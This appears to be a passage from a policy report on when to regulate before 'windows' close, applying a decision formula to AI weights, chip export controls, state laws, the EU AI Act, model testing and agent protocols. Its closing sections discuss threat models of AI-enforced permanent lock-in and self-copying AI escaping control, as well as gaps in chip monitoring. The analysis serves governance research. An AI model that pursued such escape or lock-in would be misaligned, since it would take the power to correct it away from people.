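Two people can therefore agree about the window and still disagree about whether to act, because one thinks the harm is less likely.

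Most windows in the five cases narrowed instead of closing, and the formula can allow for that. With the original numbers and no risk of a rule sticking, adding a 50% chance that waiting triples the cost of action from 10 to 30 lowers the threshold for q from 26% to about 15%. An advocate of early action doesn't need to prove that later action would be impossible if it would be expensive enough. Harm done during the delay, such as the illness caused by old power stations, strengthens the case for acting early.

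The case for acting early is weaker when people don't yet know which problem a rule should address. If an early rule has only an 80% chance of addressing the right problem, and failure leaves people where they would have been if they had waited, the threshold rises from 26% to 35%. If the chance is 50%, the threshold rises to 63%. For the same reason, Hyland's doubts about a MIRV ban matter even to someone who is sure the window was closing.

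The seven questions help to estimate q, though they won't produce a number. The referendum research offers a rough starting point for ordinary laws: just over 60% of narrowly defeated measures were not in force a century later. But that was largely because people stopped trying to pass them. If a harm becomes obvious, people start trying again, so q should be lower for visible harms than for ones that few people notice. The question about evidence also matters because the formula assumes that waiting reveals whether the harm is real. If nobody is allowed or paid to look, people who wait will face the same uncertainty later with less time to act.

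### Rules can be irreversible too

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general principle in a 1974 article, "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility", using the example of wild land that someone might develop. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build later, but nobody can restore the land after building on it. When people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, the benefit of developing it now has to cover the value of the option they give up. Arrow and Fisher called this value quasi-option value and showed that it exists even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

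Releasing a technology that nobody can recall is like building on the land, and a temporary restriction is like leaving it alone. Suppose a restriction costs 10 at first and another 30 if it becomes permanent. The harm from an unrestricted release would again be 100, with a probability of 0.3. A planner who compares only the permanent choices finds that release costs 30 on average and restriction costs 40, so release wins. But the planner could also restrict for now and lift the restriction if the harm turns out not to be real. On average that costs

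10 + 0.3 × 30 = 19

which is less than either permanent choice. The option to lift the restriction is worth 21.

That calculation assumes governments will lift an unneeded restriction. If an unneeded restriction has a 50% chance of staying in place, the expected loss rises by 0.7 × 0.5 × 30 = 10.5, to 29.5, which makes the temporary restriction barely better than release. If it is certain to stay in place, the restriction is effectively permanent and the expected loss is 40.

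Irreversibility is therefore an argument for caution only when the cautious rule is easier to undo than the technology it controls. People who propose an early rule should answer the questions about vetoes, defaults and dependence for both the technology and the rule. The EU's 1990 definition of a GMO, which later unintentionally covered gene-edited plants, would have done badly on the questions about the rule.

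The formula also shows when an expiry date is worth having. In the earlier example, a sticky rule raised the threshold to 39%. An expiry date that cuts the chance of sticking from 50% to 10% lowers the threshold to about 29%. But if it also creates a 20% chance that a needed rule lapses and the harm follows, the threshold rises to about 51%, which is worse than having no expiry date. A scheduled review that keeps the rule in force until someone decides to change it is less likely to let a needed rule lapse, but more likely to leave an unneeded one in place.

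The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which was narrow and due for review within months, meets the test more easily than most early rules. Suppose the harm had only a 1% chance of being real but would have been a thousand times as bad as the pause. If the pause had no chance of becoming permanent, it was worthwhile as long as q exceeded about 10%. In 1974, nobody knew how to remove an engineered bacterium from the environment once it could survive outside the laboratory.

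## What the indicators say about AI governance

Nobody knows how to recall an AI model once its developer has posted its weights online. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and anyone can copy the file and run it. Several researchers and one of the largest AI companies argue that, because of steps like publishing weights, governments will soon lose the chance to control the technology. They don't all have the same window for action in mind, and they propose different responses.

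### Who says the window is closing

The most detailed claim comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Barnett wants to protect an option: governments that later decide to restrain AI development should still be able to. In his plan they would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let rival countries check. The plan targets training because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips) to train, while the finished model runs on a few. He lists fifteen ways to lose the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

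| Rating | Ways to lose the option |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less computing; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can copy itself and survive unaided |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
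| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

All five entries in the top row involve knowledge or software that people can copy, and none is political. This fits the historical cases, where most windows that closed did so because of something nobody could undo. The match is weak confirmation because the ratings are Barnett's own judgement.

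Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity and wants an international halt, so he has a reason to value this option. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 GPUs to train today. If the trend continued, a limit on large data centres would be useless in a little over eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two at the fast one, because ten GPUs would then be enough.

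He concludes that governments should act early because clear signals may come too late. But not knowing the deadline doesn't mean it is near, so his case depends heavily on the early steps having a low cost. Under the previous section's decision rule, the chance of closure needed to justify early action falls from 26% to about 2% when the cost of acting falls from 10 to 1. Keeping track of chips, one of his proposals, may cost that little. Another, limiting direct sales to small buyers so that they rent computing power instead, probably costs more.

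On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Nobody could observe that deadline passing. The only date he gives is political, since he wants Congress to act before it adjourns. If it doesn't, supporters of regulation may not lose much, because Democrats take over the House in January and the leading bill is already changing to protect stronger state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

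OpenAI would have to obey the rules Lehane proposes, but it would also gain from a single national standard and from helping to write it. Eight weeks earlier, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned against "policy creep" in the states. In September he endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and cited the recent jump in capabilities. His change of position suggests that the political window was opening that summer.

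In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare now but hold off on strict regulation. They want reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and expert agencies, all of which take years to build. They warn that if governments wait to start until the risks are unmistakable, the window for a proportionate response will probably have closed. They also think regulation is harder to undo than people expect, which makes them cautious about early rules too. The paper, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists Winter as the institute's director and Bullock as a senior research fellow. Governments that followed their advice would need more of the expertise the institute supplies.

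The argument for spending almost without limit on preparation is that even a 5% chance of helping with such a large transition would justify the money. The same argument supports nearly any project with a small chance of success, so a government can't use it to choose between them. Preparation also protects only the option to regulate later models. Even a well-staffed agency can't retrieve model weights that someone published before it had finished hiring.

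In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international agreement is close to impossible today and may become possible only after a crisis. They cite the nuclear safety conventions that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crash. Such openings are brief, so the paper recommends that governments draft treaty texts and agree on emergency powers beforehand. These are policy windows in John Kingdon's sense, which recur. The Ford Foundation supported the research, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, published it. The paper also recommends more scenario exercises, which Chatham House runs.

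The ozone hole supports the view that a crisis can lead to binding limits, since it helped persuade governments to add limits on CFCs to a convention that had none. But the CFCs that caused the hole were already in the air by the time governments became alarmed. A crisis caused by a published AI model could likewise lead to an agreement about later models while the first one stayed in circulation.

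### Six choices

The table applies the seven questions to six choices as they stand in December 2026. As before, a score of 0 means hardly any obstacle to the outcome named at the top, and a score of 2 means a serious one. In the historical cases, windows with totals of 3 and 4 stayed open, and those with 7 or more narrowed. Four of the six totals here fall between those two groups.

| | Weights: keeping dangerous models out of circulation | Chips: knowing where they are | State laws: room for stronger rules | EU AI Act: new core definitions | US testing: a legal duty | Agent protocols: identified agents |
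|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving together | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One party can block | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Default | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dependence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial fix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total without recall | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Closest case | Engineered organisms | CFCs | Recombinant DNA bills | GM crop definition | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Third-party cookies |
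| Verdict so far | Closed for published models, narrowed for later ones | Narrowed | Stayed open | Stayed open | Stayed open | Stayed open |

### Published weights

Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models total about one terabyte. A fast home connection could download that in a little over two hours. Even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody has found a way to prove to outsiders that every copy has been deleted.

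The closest historical case to releasing a model's weights is releasing an engineered organism. A bacterium with a competitive disadvantage dies out on its own, whereas an outdated model stays intact on people's disks after they stop using it. The weights are easier to manage in another respect, because they spread only when people copy them and the harm they can do depends on how well others have prepared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaks of a "defenders window", in which the best AI helps people repair critical systems before powerful means of attack become common. If he is right, withholding a model's weights for a year could be quite valuable even if similar weights appear later.

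Lehane opposes using safety rules to restrict open models, most of which, he says, don't compete at the frontier. He would apply the rules only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. But he expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. As the frontier moves, an open model as capable as the systems that worry him now could fall outside his rules. That matters if the danger comes from passing a fixed level of ability, as it would for help with making a biological weapon, rather than from being the most capable model.

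The window for recalling any published model is *closed*. The window for keeping later dangerous models out of circulation has *narrowed*, because the number of developers who would have to agree grows each year as training gets cheaper.

### Chips and export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China. The rules are easy to change, and the Commerce Department has changed course four times in about eighteen months:

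- In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule from the last days of the Biden administration.
- In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, and began to review applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applicants must list any remote users based in China or owned by Chinese companies, under the rule from BIS, the department's export control bureau.
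- In May 2026 BIS (2026) said that companies with headquarters in China still needed licences for chips they used elsewhere.
- In November it restricted sales to independent data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports.

The chips are harder to get back. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many left in the year before the May guidance, and BIS did not make legitimate data centres stop using the ones they had. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. By Barnett's figures, that is several times what is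 needed to train a leading model, though someone would have to gather the chips in one place.

CFCs are the closest case to advanced chips because a revised rule stops new shipments but leaves the existing stock alone. The comparison is also somewhat encouraging, since a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, just as a few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Chips differ from CFCs in two ways. Inspectors can find a chip and switch it off, which nobody can do with a gas. Once emissions stop, the stock of CFCs in the air slowly shrinks, while an untracked chip can become more useful with age. If training efficiency triples each year, a chip that still works after three years can do what 27 such chips could do when it was new.

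Congress is considering adding a remedy, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. The act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips. The main trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's staff told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, that they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, so this is one side's account.

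In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year to impose the first requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This wording would tie the requirement to the technology available when the bill becomes law. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections, one of the permitted methods, would let smugglers move chips before the inspectors arrive.

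The window for establishing where most advanced chips are has *narrowed*. Most are still in large data centres, so a register would cover most of them, but the whereabouts of some are already unknown.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most capable models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

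The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without passing one of its own, Broadband Breakfast reports. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. No court had settled the question by late November, but the pressure may already have had an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while it faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

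A federal statute would do more to limit the states. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill to suspend certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal requirements a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

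In 1977 Congress had the same argument over whether federal law should override towns' rules on recombinant DNA, and it passed nothing. But NIH could hold most of the country's researchers to one set of rules as a condition of its grants. No agency has similar power over AI companies, so if Congress passes nothing again, state rules will matter more than the towns' rules did.

The verdict on stronger state rules is *stayed open*, and a federal floor would not change it. A permanent federal ceiling would raise the total in the table from 3 to 5, because undoing it would take another act of Congress. A three-year ceiling would be much easier to reverse, since the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But three years is a long time in AI, even at the slow end of Barnett's range.

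The three laws also limit one another slightly. Lehane wants states to keep copying the same core provisions until they amount to a national standard. The more alike the laws become, the more complaints about compliance costs a state will face if it departs from them. But American laws on limited liability companies also converged, and the first version of a provision wasn't especially likely to become the standard one.

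### The EU AI Act

*The closing window for AI governance*, published in mid-2025 by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, said that the AI Act had taken over three years to pass and "will be difficult to amend". It warned that a premature law could lock institutions into the wrong course.

The Commission proposed the first substantive amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. The change to the definition behind the EU's GM rules had taken three years from proposal to law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists delays, lighter duties for some businesses and some additional banned practices among the amendment's changes. The biggest delay is for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The obligations for these systems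 moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review (2026).

The amendment arrived six days before the old deadline. Without it, duties that many companies weren't ready for would have begun automatically, so everyone who wanted to avoid that had a reason to agree. Europe's GM rules had no such deadline. A deadline seems to speed up legislation when people dislike what happens if it passes, but it works best for those who want a postponement.

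The amendment changed the structure of the law less. It keeps the act's basic approach of setting rules by level of risk, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission is making smaller adjustments through guidance, including draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes. Winter and Bullock point out that guidance can't change the act's choice to regulate general-purpose models rather than companies, though regulators have much freedom to decide which models pose a "systemic risk". As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that follow.

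The 1990 definition of a GMO caused similar trouble when breeders began to edit genes. It did more damage because a crop that fell under it needed an approval that governments rarely gave, whereas an AI company that falls under the act has duties to meet but can usually still sell its product. The verdict for the deadlines is *stayed open*, and so far it is the same for the core definitions, because no serious attempt to replace them has failed.

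### Testing before release

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lehane wrote in July that officials were already testing models for their hacking abilities while they worked out the standards, and hoped to finish by early August. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

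US oversight of AI models may be less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

This resembles the early regulation of recombinant DNA, when a small field followed voluntary rules and a government agency could punish those who didn't. But NIH published its guidelines and held public hearings on them. Outsiders can't point out mistakes in testing rules they can't read, and even the NIH guidelines soon needed correcting.

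A president can cancel an arrangement that an earlier president ordered. Winter and Bullock describe a proposed rule from the Biden years that would have required about five companies to report to BIS every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

The verdict on a legal duty to submit models for testing is *stayed open*. The main risk is that Congress loses interest in requiring testing because the voluntary system works well enough, and a later administration then abandons the voluntary system.

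### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software, and it needs a common protocol to do so. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation. The first version had no standard way to check what an agent was allowed to do, but engineers added one within five months.

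An AI agent and a tool agree on a protocol version when they connect, as browsers and web servers do for encryption, so each pair can upgrade without waiting for the rest. A reliable way for agents to show whom they are acting for will be harder to introduce. A website can't turn away unidentified agents until most agents identify themselves, and developers have little reason to add identification until websites require it.

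Third-party cookies are the closest case, because an industry also grew up around the weaker default there. The comparison would fail if businesses wanted identification for their own reasons, as banks and shops probably will when agents start spending money. The verdict is *stayed open*. This is one of the few choices where following the advice to act before an industry depends on the weaker default would have little downside.

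### The case against using history

The strongest objection to all these comparisons is that AI differs from the earlier technologies in ways that make their records misleading.

One difference is speed. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that each year the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1,700 to 3,400 over the three years it took to pass the AI Act. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits in about a year, which was fast for chemicals that industry had used for half a century, but several generations of AI models might appear in that time.

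The deeper difference is that AI could enforce a rule. In every historical case, an arrangement lasted only as long as people kept it going. They lost interest, retired, changed their minds or lost elections, which is why so many narrowed windows eventually reopened. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could remove these sources of change:

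1. An institution could store a detailed statement of its goals as digital data, with enough copies and error correction to preserve it almost indefinitely.
2. AI systems could carry out those goals without ageing. The institution could compare later systems with the originals to catch any drift.
3. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, nobody inside or outside could overturn it.

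*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that an institution run by AGI to pursue a fixed set of values could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) similarly argues that decisions made this century could have permanent effects. It adds that whoever settles distant star systems first may be able to hold them against any later challenger.

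In the historical cases, a voting rule or a lobby usually delayed change, and only something physically irreversible prevented it. If AI could enforce a political order indefinitely, this main lesson of the cases would no longer hold, because that order would be as hard to undo as the release of a gas.

### How far the objection goes

The speed of AI progress is the weaker half of the objection. Rapid progress shortens the life of any rule that names a particular capability or cost, but it hurts early rules as much as late ones. Some institutions have also moved quickly. The Commerce Department can rewrite chip rules within months, and the EU amended the AI Act before its main duties had begun. Rapid progress also creates political openings, as OpenAI's change of position over the summer shows. The objection does hold for anything irreversible. If efficiency improves quickly, a dangerous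 model becomes cheap to train sooner, and there is less time to find the missing chips.

Finnveden and his co-authors show what enforcement would be feasible if AI reliably kept the goals people gave it and some power were strong enough to install it. Developers can't yet guarantee that reliability. Lehane writes that AI systems are not yet improving themselves through successive generations without human direction. Unreliable AI is a concern in its own right, but it would be poorly suited to enforcing a permanent constitution.

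In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises related predictions that people will gradually and irreversibly lose influence as AI takes over economic and political work. He objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or power tend to organise, and their resistance can slow a technology or reverse a trend. He cites Roland's *War and Technology*, which compares a technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

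Jedlička's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks the drift is inevitable, but a poor one to Finnveden and his co-authors, because the institution they describe would have the means to defeat resistance. The point applies mainly to the years before such an institution exists, when strikes, elections and lawsuits still work and present governments have to choose.

Even a small chance of a permanent outcome can justify a large effort, but the same reasoning counts against some of the proposed safeguards. A worldwide system that monitored every large group of chips, restricted research and punished violators would be powerful, and whoever controlled it could try to make it permanent. Barnett's plan would reduce the chance that someone builds the AI needed for a lasting order, but it might also provide some of the means to enforce one. Anyone worried about permanent lock-in has to ask how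 people could later dissolve the safeguard, and should be especially reluctant to let AI systems decide how to enforce or amend its rules.

### What a policymaker could build in

Governments can take some precautions without knowing which of these claims is right.

A legislature could require a public review of each AI rule every year or two, with the rule staying in force until somebody changes it. That suits safety rules, which could lapse through inattention if they expired automatically. An expiry date makes more sense for a law that takes powers away from others, such as a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules. Events can also trigger reviews. Winter and Bullock favour "if-then" rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, such as tests showing that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to set the triggers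 for their emergency powers in advance, subject to democratic control.

*Definitions that regulators can change.* In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another law to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such thresholds instead.

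Letting an agency set the threshold has drawbacks. The $100 million figure probably reassured small companies that the law would never apply to them, and agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. As a reasonable compromise, the statute could state its purpose and the limits of the agency's power, and the agency could set the threshold within those limits after public notice. NIH repeatedly revised its guidelines under a similar procedure. An agency can loosen a definition as easily as tighten it, so it matters that the agency publishes its reasons.

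A register of where AI chips are could start with the manufacturers, who know what they made and whom they sold it to. Buyers would then report when they moved or resold a chip, and location checks or surprise inspections would catch some false reports. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) examines how well location checks would work and what they would cost. The Chip Security Act, in the version Rehman quotes, covers only chips in foreign countries. That would help against smuggling, but most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, and China would be very unlikely to agree to limits on training while those went uncounted.

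Keeping records of chips doesn't restrict anyone's research, and a government can stop collecting them if it never needs them. Starting late is harder to correct, because companies close, sellers lose their paperwork and smugglers don't keep records. A register that opened in 2027 would already have to treat several hundred thousand chips as missing.
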